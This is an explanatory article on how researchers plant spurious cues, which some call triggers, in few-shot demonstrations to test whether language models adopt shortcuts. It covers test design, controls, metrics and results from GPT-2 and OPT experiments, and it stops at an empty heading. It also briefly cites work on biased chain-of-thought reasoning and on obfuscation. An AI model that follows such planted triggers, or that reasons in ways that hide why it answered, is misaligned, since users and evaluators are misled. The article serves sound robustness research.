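# Planted Spurious Cues in Few-Shot Prompts: How Language Models Adopt Them and How This Is Tested

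## Few-shot prompts, shortcuts and planted cues

A few-shot prompt shows a language model a handful of solved examples of a task, followed by a new case to solve. The model has to infer the task from the examples, without retraining. If the examples contain another pattern, such as a stray phrase that appears only beside one of the answers, the model may rely on that pattern instead. Since 2023, researchers have studied this by planting such phrases and checking whether the model's answers follow them.

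Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews, each with its answer, and then a fifth without one:

| Review | Answer |
|---|---|
| A warm, funny film with a superb cast. The cinema is on Mill Street. | positive |
| The plot drags and the jokes fall flat. | negative |
| Beautifully shot, and moving to the last minute. The cinema is on Mill Street. | positive |
| Two hours of wooden acting. | negative |
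| A dull script and an even duller ending. The cinema is on Mill Street. | ? |

Both positive reviews end by saying where the cinema is, and neither negative one does. Two rules therefore fit all four reviews: answer "positive" if the reviewer liked the film and "negative" if not, or answer "positive" if the text mentions Mill Street and "negative" if not. The fifth review mentions Mill Street, but the reviewer disliked the film, so the opinion rule gives "negative" and the cue rule gives "positive". In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added the sentence "This is a shortcut" to reviews in much the same way, and most of their models lost a good deal of accuracy on cases like the fifth.

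### The basic terms

In-context learning means doing a new task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Each worked example is called a demonstration, and its answer is called its label. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) describes how a model classifies a text this way. Given the whole prompt, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The experimenter compares the probabilities of the label words, here "positive" and "negative", and takes the more likely one as the answer. The procedure does not separate content from noise in a demonstration, so the street name enters the calculation as text, just as "wooden acting" does.

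A decision rule assigns an answer to every possible input. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) treat tasks of this kind as rule inference, and they found that a single demonstration with a corrupted rule substantially lowered performance. In the film prompt, by contrast, all four labels are correct. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) distinguishes whether a demonstration is correct for the task from whether it helps the model with the next input.

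A shortcut is a decision rule that fits the given examples but fails when the cue it relies on no longer predicts the correct answer. The term comes from research on trained networks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would have worked: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. The network used position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around.

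A spurious correlation makes such a rule available, though the usage of this term is less settled. In statistics it means a correlation without causation, produced by chance or by a third factor. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights. The moon governs both, and changing the tide would not light up the sky. Yet the correlation is stable and useful for predicting the tide. Machine learning researchers usually mean something closer to the definition in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), a feature that is useful in the training data but unreliable in general.

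Bell and Wang also found that few papers relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers objected to correlations that were irrelevant to the task, that would not hold on new data, that a person would not use, or that would do harm if used. These grounds can conflict, but the Mill Street sentence is an easy case because it has no bearing on the opinion, it would mislead on other reviews, and no sensible reader would use it.

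### Why the examples cannot settle the rule

The cue rule fits all four demonstrations, so they alone can't show that it is wrong. A finite set of examples always fits more than one rule, a condition that researchers call underspecification.

The four demonstrations only weakly constrain which rule a learner can infer. Suppose there are a hundred further reviews, each of which could get either label. A rule that agrees with the demonstrations can label these hundred in any way, so 2¹⁰⁰ different labellings fit, more than a million trillion trillion. Nearly all are absurd, but the demonstrations do not exclude them. The learner's inductive bias has to do that, meaning the assumptions that lead it to prefer some rules over others before it sees the evidence.

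Some of the surplus rules are reasonable, such as one that combines the two above: answer "positive" if Mill Street appears, and otherwise go by the opinion. This mixed rule gives the same answer as the pure cue rule on the fifth review, but a different one on a favourable review that lacks the sentence. The larger models that Tang and colleagues tested behaved more like the mixed rule, since cues in the demonstrations barely changed their accuracy on ordinary reviews. A model that looked only for the cue would have given every ordinary review the same label.

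Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, put the condition formally. Let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be two functions that each assign 0 or 1 to a text. In the film prompt *h*₁ would be 1 if the reviewer liked the film, and *h*₂ would be 1 if the text mentions Mill Street. The demonstrations leave the choice between them open if, for every demonstration *x* with label *y*,

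*y* = *h*₁(*x*) = *h*₂(*x*).

This condition does not depend on the number of demonstrations. Si and colleagues used sixteen per prompt, but sixteen thousand would have left the same tie as long as the two features always matched. A single demonstration in which they differ breaks the tie. For example, if the prompt includes a hostile review that mentions Mill Street and is labeled "negative", the cue rule no longer fits. Without such a demonstration, Si and colleagues argue, in-context learning succeeds only if the model's bias happens to suit the task or if something else, such as a written instruction, supplies a suitable bias.

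People also have to guess when the examples fit more than one rule. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, built sentences that each carry two features, such as "The duck is in the canyon", which names both an animal and an outdoor place. They showed participants two labelled sentences, one per label, under an instruction with the decisive category blanked out, and asked for the label of a third. Participants scored about 50%, as expected when the examples don't show which feature matters. The exception was a task in which the label depended on whether the sentence contained a negation, where they scored 100% with no more information than before. The researchers suggest that negation stands out to people, so they guess it first. High accuracy can therefore come from a prior preference that happens to match the task, and the same preference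 would cause errors on a task it didn't match.

Whether a model that follows a planted cue has made a mistake depends partly on how clearly the prompt indicates the task. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and Si and colleagues note that a user could have meant either of two features that predict the labels equally well. This ambiguity is a strong reason not to call the model's answer a mistake when the labels are bare symbols like 0 and 1. It is a much weaker reason in the film prompt, where the words "positive" and "negative" appear beside reviews and nearly name the task. A model that answers "positive" to the fifth review has overlooked evidence in the prompt beyond how the texts and labels are paired.

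### Preferences a model brings and patterns it picks up

A model might also answer "positive" for a reason unrelated to Mill Street. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) separates two sources of error. Instinctive shortcuts are preferences the model brings to any prompt, while acquired shortcuts are patterns it picks up from the demonstrations in the prompt.

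Song and colleagues take most of their categories of instinctive shortcuts from *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023). A model may prefer certain label words whatever the context, be swayed by the prompt's format or the order of its parts, or associate the vocabulary of a subject area with a particular label. Zhao and colleagues had measured some of this in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. On a test with fourteen equally common topics, GPT-3 chose the label "book" eleven times as often as "artist", and it tended to favour label names that are common in ordinary writing. When they gave it two labelled film reviews and then the string "N/A" in place of a third, it put the probability of "Positive" at 61.8%, even though there was no opinion to judge.

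The acquired kind includes cues in the wording, the writing style and the position of a piece of text, and the Mill Street sentence belongs here. Favouring a label because most of the demonstrations carry it is also acquired, and Song and colleagues list it under "group dynamics", whereas favouring a label because its name was common in the model's training text is instinctive. They also count a pull towards whichever label came last as instinctive, because it operates regardless of the texts' content. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, three quarters of the demonstrations were positive but the last was negative, and a small version of GPT-3 answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time.

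The distinction between instinctive preferences and acquired shortcuts is not sharp. A preference for the last label can only take effect when the prompt contains demonstrations, and Song and colleagues class one failure of multi-step reasoning as instinctive while granting that it seems to depend on the examples. They also suspect that instinctive preferences make some acquired shortcuts easier to pick up. If so, a study of acquired shortcuts can go wrong by ignoring instinctive preferences.

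For planted cues, though, experimenters can tell acquired shortcuts from instinctive preferences by deleting the Mill Street sentence from the demonstrations, leaving it in the fifth review, and asking again. If the model still answers "positive", it did not get that answer from the pairing of sentence and label. The film prompt already rules out a preference for the most frequent label, because it has as many negative labels as positive ones. It also rules out a preference for the last label, which is negative and would favour the right answer. A general preference for the word "positive" remains possible, so experimenters need a comparison without the cue. Planted-cue experiments study shortcuts acquired from the text of the demonstrations, so they need to hold instinctive preferences constant.

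### Why experimenters plant cues

Ordinary text contains many accidental regularities, and a prompt writer can easily include one without noticing. For example, if the writer takes all the favourable reviews from one website and all the hostile ones from another, the two groups will also differ in house style.

Researchers usually don't know which natural shortcut a model is using. This was a problem for Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), who wanted to check methods that highlight the words behind a model's decision but had no independent record of which words mattered. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, they made up tokens that occurred nowhere in their data, inserted them into some training texts and let the tokens determine the label. Models trained on the altered data scored close to 100% on a test that only the tokens could solve, while models trained on the original data scored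 50%, which is chance. The researchers then knew that the models trained on the altered data were relying on the planted tokens.

Natural cues are also difficult to study because they are often part of the meaning. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) contrast punctuation in a review, which a reader can ignore, with a word like "not", which a reader needs. Negation words may appear with negative labels more often than they should, and a model may rely on them too heavily, but a model that ignored them would misread "not good". When a model's answers change along with a negation word, the experimenter has to work out how much of the change was legitimate. A planted cue such as a cinema's address avoids this problem because it has no bearing on whether the review is positive.

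Planting also lets the experimenter set the strength of the correlation. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, a study of trained classifiers, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) inserted tokens that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training set and 90% in another, then reversed the relation in the test. They call this arrangement a label-generated feature because the label comes first and determines which token is inserted, so the token cannot cause the label. The film prompt has the same structure, with 100% agreement.

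The drawback of such cues is that they are unrealistic. Few people end their reviews with the same sentence about a street, and a model's response to one doesn't show how often real prompts contain anything comparable. Tang and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also using Shakespearean and biblical prose styles as cues, which are closer to what a careless choice of examples might produce.

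### From trained networks to prompts

Animals also learn to rely on spurious cues, which psychologists who study them call unintended cue learning. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour, even though rats see colour poorly, but were actually smelling the paint. Trained networks pick up similar habits. A system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays did badly on scans from hospitals it had not met in training, because it had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal marker on the scan, and to rely on how common pneumonia was there. Models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another relied on words such as "not". In all these cases the learner acquired the habit over many trials or training examples.

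Tang and colleagues asked whether the same thing happens when a model isn't trained and only reads a prompt. They described their work as, to the best of their knowledge, the first on shortcuts without training. Taken broadly, that claim is open to dispute. Zhao and colleagues had shown in 2021 that GPT-3 over-predicts the label most common in its demonstrations, which Song and colleagues now count as an acquired shortcut. Tamkin and colleagues had tested prompts with two competing features in 2022, and had named shortcut learning as one form of the ambiguity they were studying. Si and colleagues posted their own experiments in May 2023, the same month as Tang and colleagues. But the features that Tamkin, Si and their colleagues tested were mostly ones a user might conceivably have asked about, such as the topic or length of a review. Tang and colleagues deliberately added cues to the demonstrations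 that nobody would want a model to follow, so that reliance on them would lead to wrong answers.

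## How to build a planted-cue test

A planted-cue test makes an irrelevant feature go with one label in the demonstrations, then measures accuracy on inputs where that feature points to the wrong answer. The notation of Tang and colleagues fits most later experiments too. A prompt *P* consists of *k* demonstrations, *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₖ, *y*ₖ, where each *x* is an input text and each *y* is its label. A new input *x* follows, and the model gives a possible answer *y* the probability

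*p*(*y* | *P*, *x*) = ∏ₜ *p*(*y*ₜ | *P*, *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

Here *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer. The model gives each token a probability based on the prompt, the input and the answer's earlier tokens, and the formula multiplies these probabilities. If the label is a single token, the result is that token's probability.

Three more symbols describe the planting. The cue is *s* (Tang and colleagues call it the trigger), the target label is *c*, and *e* is the function that inserts the cue into a text. If a text consists of the tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, then

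*e*(*x*, *s*) = *w*₁, …, *w*ⱼ, *s*, *w*ⱼ₊₁, …, *w*ₙ,

where *j* can be anything from 0 (the cue comes first) to *n* (it comes last). In the film prompt, *s* is the sentence about Mill Street, *c* is "positive", and *e* adds the sentence at the end. The experimenter replaces every demonstration (*x*ᵢ, *c*) with (*e*(*x*ᵢ, *s*), *c*) and leaves the others alone. The prompt then supports two routes to the target label: *x* → *c*, from the meaning of the text, and *s* → *c*, from the cue. To separate them, the experimenter inserts *s* into test inputs whose true label is not *c*.

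### Choosing the task and the labels

The model must be able to do the task from demonstrations. Otherwise, there is no intended rule for the cue to displace. The smallest model that Tang and colleagues tested, GPT2-base, scored 50.21% on SST-2, a set of film reviews with two labels, and a planted word lowered that score by 0.21 points. The model was already guessing, so the small drop doesn't show that it resisted the cue. On a set of offensive and inoffensive posts, both GPT-2 models labelled every post offensive, and the researchers left those results out.

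Jiao and colleagues apply a stricter check. They use tasks on which models score near chance without demonstrations and much better with four, six or eight, so the models must be getting the rule from the prompt. Film reviews would probably fail this check, since a capable model can judge a review without any examples. When the rule is unfamiliar, the model's only alternative to the cue is what it can infer from the same few demonstrations. A model that already knows the task can also rely on that ability, so following the cue is a more surprising failure, but resisting it may only mean that the model made little use of the demonstrations.

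Label words also matter because they can reveal the task. Tang and colleagues mostly use "positive" and "negative", while Si and colleagues use "0" and "1" in their basic set-up. Arbitrary labels suit a study of which rule a model prefers when the prompt favours neither, while meaningful labels suit a study of whether a cue can pull a model away from a task the labels help it recognise. Results from one design don't carry over to the other. Si and colleagues confirmed this when they replaced the arbitrary labels with meaningful words and many of the answers changed.

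### Choosing the cue

Tang and colleagues planted letter strings such as "cf", symbols, common words, rare words such as "solipsism", whole sentences and prose styles. The cue should have no bearing on the task, which is harder to ensure than it looks. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* reports that GPT-J, when given random words from a hate-speech dataset, assigned "hate" a probability of 0.95. Random English words produced no such preference. So a word from the dataset's vocabulary can favour a label before any demonstration has paired the two.

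Some published cues have this weakness. One feature in Si and colleagues' sentiment experiments is whether the review contains the word "nice", which is itself mildly approving. Tang and colleagues name "water" as their main word cue in their set-up but "movie" in their results. This matters because "movie" appears in both positive and negative film reviews. If a negative demonstration happens to contain it, the cue no longer predicts the label perfectly.

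A cue can also be too familiar to the model. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) marked the correct option in multiple-choice demonstrations with a black square. Earlier papers had used the same symbol, so recent models might have read about it in training. Chua and Evans repeated the test with a white square and got similar results.

Experimenters can also select texts in which a natural feature already correlates with the label, instead of inserting a cue. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, did this with length. They built prompts of sixteen demonstrations from the eight longest texts of one class and the eight shortest of the other, then reversed the assignment, and used randomly chosen demonstrations as the baseline. They sorted the test inputs into six bins by length and reported accuracy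 for each class in each bin. If a model has learned that short texts belong to class 1, its accuracy on class 1 should fall as the texts get longer. This design is realistic because nothing odd is added to the texts. But long texts differ from short ones in more than length, and the experimenter cannot produce a long and a short version of the same review without rewriting it.

With natural features, a low score may also come from harder test inputs. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, faced this problem with datasets known to contain accidental regularities. For each task, they also used "adversarial" datasets designed to lack those regularities. With ordinary demonstrations, models did worse on adversarial inputs than on ordinary ones. The models might have picked up the regularities, or the adversarial inputs might have been harder. Weber and colleagues then kept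 the adversarial inputs fixed and changed only the demonstrations. Accuracy barely changed, so difficulty accounted for part of the original gap. Changing the demonstrations while holding the test inputs constant is good practice with inserted cues as well.

### Planting it in the demonstrations

The Mill Street sentence appears with only one label. Experimenters can instead use a feature with two values, one for each label, as Si and colleagues do. For example, all the texts labelled 1 might end in an exclamation mark and all those labelled 0 in a full stop. An inserted sentence could do the same by placing the cinema on Mill Street in every positive review and on Park Road in every negative one.

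The two designs are similar when every positive demonstration contains the Mill Street sentence and no negative one does, because the absence of the sentence then also predicts "negative". They differ more when only some of the positive demonstrations contain it. Tang and colleagues call the share of all demonstrations that contain the cue the injection rate. In a prompt with four positive and four negative reviews, the rate is 50% if all the positive reviews have the sentence and 12.5% if only one does. At 12.5%, the sentence still predicts "positive", but its absence no longer reliably predicts "negative", because three positive reviews also lack it.

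A cue planted on only one label resembles a stray phrase that a careless prompt writer might leave in, and inputs without the cue serve as a natural baseline. A feature with two values, one for each label, lets the experimenter test for errors in both directions, but often no neutral input exists because every text has some length and some final punctuation mark.

Experimenters also have to choose where to put the cue. Tang and colleagues put it at the end of each text in their main experiments, just before the label. A fixed position gives the model a pattern to learn in addition to the wording, and they found larger effects with fixed positions than with random ones. Random placement better imitates an accidental phrase. Either way, experimenters should insert the cue the same way in the demonstrations and the test inputs. Otherwise a model that had learned "the last sentence mentions Mill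 Street" would look unaffected when that sentence appeared at the start.

### Building the conflict test set

Tang and colleagues insert the cue into all test examples whose label differs from *c*. In a two-label task with one target label, those examples all have the same true label. A model that answers "positive" to everything scores 50% on an ordinary test set with equal numbers of both labels and 0% on a conflict set that contains only negative reviews. Its accuracy appears to drop by 50 points because of the cue, although the model has learned nothing about it. A model with a fixed preference for "negative" would score 100% on the same conflict set, which could hide a real effect.

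Experimenters can guard against this by also measuring accuracy on the same negative reviews without the cue. The model that always answers "positive" then scores 0% both times and shows no drop. They can also repeat the test with "negative" as the target label and average the two results. Si and colleagues avoid the problem by balancing their 1,200 test inputs. In half of them, the intended feature points to 1 and the other feature to 0, and in the other half it is the reverse, so a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%.

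Other tasks need a different kind of conflict. In one of their extraction tasks, Tang and colleagues have the model find the director's name in a question about a film. They put "##" on both sides of that name in the demonstrations, but around an actor's name in the test input. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) use multiple-choice questions. They put a black square beside the correct option in each demonstration, whatever its letter, and beside an incorrect option in the final question.

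### The two controls

Accuracy on the conflict set can fall even if the model hasn't learned to associate the cue with the label. The cue sentence might make the demonstrations less useful as examples of the task, or make the test reviews harder to judge. One control measures the first effect by adding the cue only to the demonstrations, and another measures the second by adding it only to the test inputs.

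Take an invented example with a hundred negative reviews, the same hundred in every condition, and "positive" as the target label. The percentages are the share of correct answers:

| | Clean test inputs | Cue in test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean demonstrations** | 90% | 88% |
| **Cue in demonstrations** | 89% | 60% |

With the cue in both places, accuracy is 30 points lower than with the cue in neither. The cue costs 1 point when it is only in the demonstrations and 2 points when it is only in the test inputs. If these separate effects simply add up, they explain 3 of the 30 points, and 27 remain for the learned association between cue and label. Written as a formula, with *A* for accuracy, the remainder is

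*A*(demonstrations only) + *A*(test inputs only) − *A*(neither) − *A*(both) = 89 + 88 − 90 − 60 = 27.

Statisticians call this quantity an interaction, meaning the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not account for.

Tang and colleagues ran both controls. They report that putting the cue only in the demonstrations changed accuracy by less than 5 points, though their figures include one gain of 6.4 points, for GPT2-large with the sentence cue. Putting the cue only in the test inputs changed accuracy by less than 4 points. Many of the drops with the cue in both places were far larger, so neither effect alone can explain them.

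The assumption that the effects add up can fail. Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 60% for some review, and adding the cue to the demonstrations lowers this by 6 points, as does adding it to the test input. Either change alone leaves the probability at 54%, so the answer stays correct. Both together lower it to 48% and flip the answer, even though the model has learned no association. If many reviews are close to the threshold, the interaction overstates what the model learned. Comparing the probabilities directly, when they are available, avoids this particular error.

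The two controls also don't test whether repetition itself might lower accuracy when the same sentence appears in both the demonstrations and the test inputs. A further control would put the sentence in one positive and one negative demonstration, as well as in the test inputs. The prompt would then contain as much stray text as before, but the sentence would no longer predict the label. If accuracy stays at 60%, repetition is the more likely cause, and if it returns to almost 90%, the pairing of cue and label was responsible.

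### Measuring reliance on the cue

Researchers report the result in several ways, which are easy to confuse because they sometimes give the same number. One is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy in the ordinary test minus accuracy on the conflict test set. In the invented example, the drop is 30 points, 3 of which the controls explain.

Si and colleagues measure agreement with each candidate rule instead. For a rule *h* and the model's answers *f*(*x*) on a conflict set *D*, they define

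*h*-accuracy = (number of inputs in *D* for which *f*(*x*) = *h*(*x*)) / (number of inputs in *D*).

With two labels, every answer on the conflict set agrees with exactly one of the two rules, so the two *h*-accuracies add up to 100%. In the invented example, the model agrees with the opinion rule on 60% of the reviews and with the cue rule on 40%. It still follows the intended rule more often, even though the cue lowered its accuracy by 30 points. The accuracy drop is therefore needed to measure how much the cue changed the results, since *h*-accuracy only shows how often the answers match each rule. A model could also have a high *h*-accuracy for the cue rule because it misjudges the reviews for some other reason, so this measure also needs the comparison without the cue.

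Chua and colleagues use the biased reasoning rate, which includes that comparison. It is the share of questions on which the model gives a particular wrong answer when the cue points to it, minus the share on which it gives the same answer without the cue. In the example, the model answers "positive" to 40 of the hundred reviews with the cue in both places and to 10 with the cue in neither, so the rate is 30 percentage points. Chua and colleagues always point the cue at a wrong answer, because a model that gave a correct cued answer might have solved the problem without relying on the cue.

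The biased reasoning rate equals the accuracy drop when there are two labels and the test inputs are the same, but it can be much smaller with four options. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% once the cue is present. If the share of responses giving the cued wrong answer rises from 5% to 25%, the rate is 20 points and the model is following the cue. If that share rises only to 10%, the rate is 5 points and most of the new errors went to options the cue did not favour, which looks more like distraction than a shortcut.

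All three measures can conceal changes that cancel out. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, therefore count switches question by question. Let *b*(*x*) be 1 if the model gives the cued answer to question *x* when the cue is present, and 0 if not, and let *u*(*x*) be the same without the cue. Averaged over all questions,

- the switch rate towards the cue is the mean of max(0, *b*(*x*) − *u*(*x*)),
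- the switch rate away from the cue is the mean of max(0, *u*(*x*) − *b*(*x*)),
- the total switch rate is the mean of |*b*(*x*) − *u*(*x*)|.

If a model switches towards the cue on half the questions and away from it on the other half, its total switch rate is 100%, but its overall share of cued answers does not change. On the same questions, the biased reasoning rate equals the rate of switching towards the cue minus the rate of switching away from it. In the invented example, 32 reviews might switch to "positive" and 2 to "negative", so the difference is again 30 and the total is 34.

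Song and colleagues list a related measure, the fluctuation rate, the share of predictions that change when the input is altered. Weber and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two sets of answers agree beyond what is expected by chance. With 34 switches, the two sets agree on 66% of the reviews. Given how often each label appears in each set, they would agree on 58% by chance. Kappa is therefore (66 − 58) / (100 − 58), or about 0.19, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Neither measure includes the direction of the changes, so they are better suited to studying general instability than to showing that a model follows a cue.

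### Order, prompt selection and chance

The demonstrations can favour a label for reasons unrelated to the cue. When Zhao and colleagues changed only the order of four demonstrations, the accuracy of a small GPT-3 model ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%. If the cued demonstrations usually come last, or if the target label is more common, the model's bias towards recent or frequent labels will look like reliance on the cue. Si and colleagues use eight demonstrations of each label, shuffle them, and correct the label probabilities for the model's bias towards particular labels. Weber and colleagues draw a new balanced set of demonstrations for every test input. Testing many inputs with only one set of demonstrations doesn't show how much of the result is due to that set.

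Choosing only the best prompts creates another problem. Tang and colleagues ranked their prompts by accuracy on a validation set and averaged over the top ten to reduce variation. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) measured the general effect of such selection on accuracy and found that prompts chosen with extra labelled examples scored 5 to 7 points higher than those chosen from the demonstrations alone. The ordinary accuracy in such a test is therefore higher than a typical user would get. Selection may also exaggerate the drop, because almost any edit to an unusually good prompt is likely to make it worse. The control with the cue only in the demonstrations can reveal this second effect, but the selected prompts are still not typical.

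Answers also change by chance, especially when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Chua and Evans found that models switched answers on about 1% to 5% of questions because of randomness and sensitivity to small changes in the prompt, and they studied only cues that produced more switches than that. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that their switch rates mix the cue's influence with random variation. For example, if a model gives the cued answer 20% of the time whether or not the cue is present, two independent answers will switch towards the cue with probability 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, and away from it equally often. Counting only switches towards the cue would make it appear to have an effect, but subtracting the rate of switches away from it gives the correct value of zero. Chance switching is a particular concern on hard questions, where the model is often guessing. Imran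 and colleagues used very difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and the untrained versions of their models got only 11% and 13% right without a cue.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of such uncertainty. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces only prediction noise. Comparing conditions question by question reduces the effect of data noise, because a review that is hard in one condition is usually hard in the other. Wang's calculations concern differences between models, but the same reasoning applies to one model with and without a cue. On a coding test with 164 questions, two models had to differ by about 11 points for a statistically significant result when Wang treated their scores as unrelated.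 Matching the questions and averaging repeated answers reduced the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends sampling several answers to each question and comparing results question by question. It advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, just to reduce noise. One reason, which Wang gives, is that a lower temperature changes the average score as well as the spread. Experiments that read the probabilities of the label words directly, as Zhao and colleagues do, avoid this noise because they don't sample an answer.

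An accuracy *p* measured on *N* questions has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). Suppose each of the four conditions in the invented example used 200 reviews. If the conditions are treated as independent, the 27-point interaction has a standard error of about 5 points and a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 37 points. The association is clearly present, but its size is uncertain. The control effects of 1 and 2 points are too small to distinguish from zero with this many reviews. These margins account for the choice of test reviews but not for the variation between sets of demonstrations, which the experimenter can estimate only by repeating all four conditions with new sets.

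## What happened when words, symbols and styles were planted

In 2023, Tang and colleagues found that one word or short sentence, planted beside a single label in four demonstrations, could make a language model get most test cases wrong. Later studies still build on these experiments, although the models are now old. The experiments used two sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and four sizes of OPT, which Meta released in 2022. The largest model had 13 billion parameters. Neither family had gone through instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow written requests.

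### A word or a sentence at the end of a review

Of the four datasets, SST-2 and MR contained film reviews and CR contained product reviews, all labelled positive or negative. The fourth, OLID, contained social media posts labelled offensive or inoffensive. The cue came at the end of a text and was either a single word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." The table gives the results for GPT2-large and the largest OPT model, averaged over the ten best prompts, with drops in percentage points.

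| Model and dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Drop with the word | Drop with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large, SST-2 | 63.3% | 51.1 | 48.1 |
| GPT2-large, MR | 63.5% | 41.5 | 52.7 |
| GPT2-large, CR | 60.0% | 8.6 | 49.7 |
| OPT-13B, SST-2 | 96.0% | 20.6 | 33.7 |
| OPT-13B, MR | 91.6% | 15.6 | 31.2 |
| OPT-13B, CR | 92.3% | 24.4 | 34.6 |
| OPT-13B, OLID | 80.1% | 15.2 | 32.2 |

On MR, the one-word cue lowered GPT2-large's accuracy from 63.46% to 22.01% on conflict inputs, where the correct label was not the target label. The model gave the target label to more than three quarters of these reviews, whereas random guessing would have given it to about half. OPT-13B was much better at the task and its accuracy fell less, but with the sentence cue it still got between 38% and 52% of the conflict inputs wrong.

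The sentence caused a larger drop than the word in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset that Tang and colleagues report, all except GPT2-large on SST-2. It isn't clear that length explains the difference. The sentence would hardly ever occur in a real review. But the word, which Tang and colleagues call both "water" and "movie", may also have appeared in reviews with the other label.

The controls suggest that the models learned to connect the cue with the label. When the word appeared only in the demonstrations, GPT2-large gained 2.5 points on MR. OPT-13B lost 1.6 points on SST-2 with the word and 3.6 with the sentence.

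However, these controls could miss a general bias towards the target label. Tang and colleagues tested the cued demonstrations on the whole ordinary test set, which contains both labels. If the demonstrations made a model favour the target label for every review, with or without the cue, accuracy would rise on that label and fall on the other, and the average might hardly change.

This could account for much of the drop in GPT2-large. With the word in the demonstrations, it scored 66.0% on clean MR reviews. If the two labels are equally common, that average could mean 100% on reviews with the target label and 32% on the rest. Adding the cue to those remaining reviews would then have lowered accuracy by only 10 points, to the 22% seen on the conflict set. The same explanation can account for much less of the drop in OPT-13B. With the sentence in the demonstrations, it scored 92.5% on clean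 SST-2 reviews, so by the same reasoning it scored at least 85% on each label. On the conflict set it scored 62.3%. At least 22 points of its drop therefore came from adding the sentence to the test reviews. Judging by the control with the cue only in the test inputs, fewer than 4 of those points came from the extra text itself. The OPT-13B results are thus better evidence of a learned shortcut than the larger drops in GPT2-large.

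The results for GPT2-base, the smallest model, are even harder to interpret. Its accuracy on CR fell by 42.5 points with the sentence cue, but it was only 52.4% to begin with, so a fixed preference for one label could explain the drop.

### Other cues, positions and prompts

On SST-2, letter strings, symbols, common words and rare words caused broadly similar drops, though symbols had a noticeably larger effect on GPT2-base and rare words a slightly larger one on the OPT models. A cue apparently doesn't need to be unusual. The common words that Tang and colleagues list include "the", which most reviews already contain. If "the" works as a cue, the model must be responding to its odd position at the end of the text, since the word alone would not separate the labels.

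Biblical and Shakespearean prose also lowered accuracy when paired with one label. But changing the style means rewriting the entire text, which may make the text harder to classify. The published figures for the control with cued demonstrations cover only the word and sentence cues.

Later evidence suggests that rewriting text in a different style itself lowers accuracy. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 three ordinary demonstrations of a task about pairs of sentences. Its accuracy was 83.9% on ordinary pairs and 72.0% on pairs whose first sentence had been rewritten in biblical style, although no demonstration had linked that style to a label. The task was different and the model much newer, so the 12 points can't simply be subtracted from the earlier drops, but part of the apparent reliance on style may have come from the rewritten text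 being harder for the models.

Tang and colleagues also varied the cue's position within the texts, placing it at the beginning, at the end or at random. The drop was largest with the cue at the end and smallest with random placement. This could be because a cue at the end is right next to the label in each demonstration, or because it is the last thing before the answer in the test review. Tang and colleagues compare the result to the known tendency of models to repeat answers from near the end of a prompt. The comparison is loose, because that tendency concerns which demonstration comes last, while this experiment moved the cue within the texts.

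The drop in accuracy grew as the number of copies of the cue word rose from one to two, four and eight. Some of that growth may again be due to the reviews being harder to classify, since eight copies of a word take up a good part of a short review.

In prompts with eight demonstrations, planting a cue in only one of them caused a larger drop than planting it in all four that had the target label. Adding demonstrations generally reduced the drop. It was largest with two demonstrations for the three smaller OPT models and with four for OPT-13B.

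The drop was similar across all four prompt templates that Tang and colleagues tried. The templates introduced the text as a "Review" or an "Input" and used either "positive" and "negative" or "good" and "bad" as labels.

Better demonstrations did not help either. Tang and colleagues sorted their prompts into good, medium and bad ones by validation accuracy, and models were susceptible to the cue even with the good ones. This makes sense, because a clear, typical review fits the cue rule as well as an obscure one. The effect was also not limited to the best prompts, which the main results had used.

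### Marking a name instead of a label

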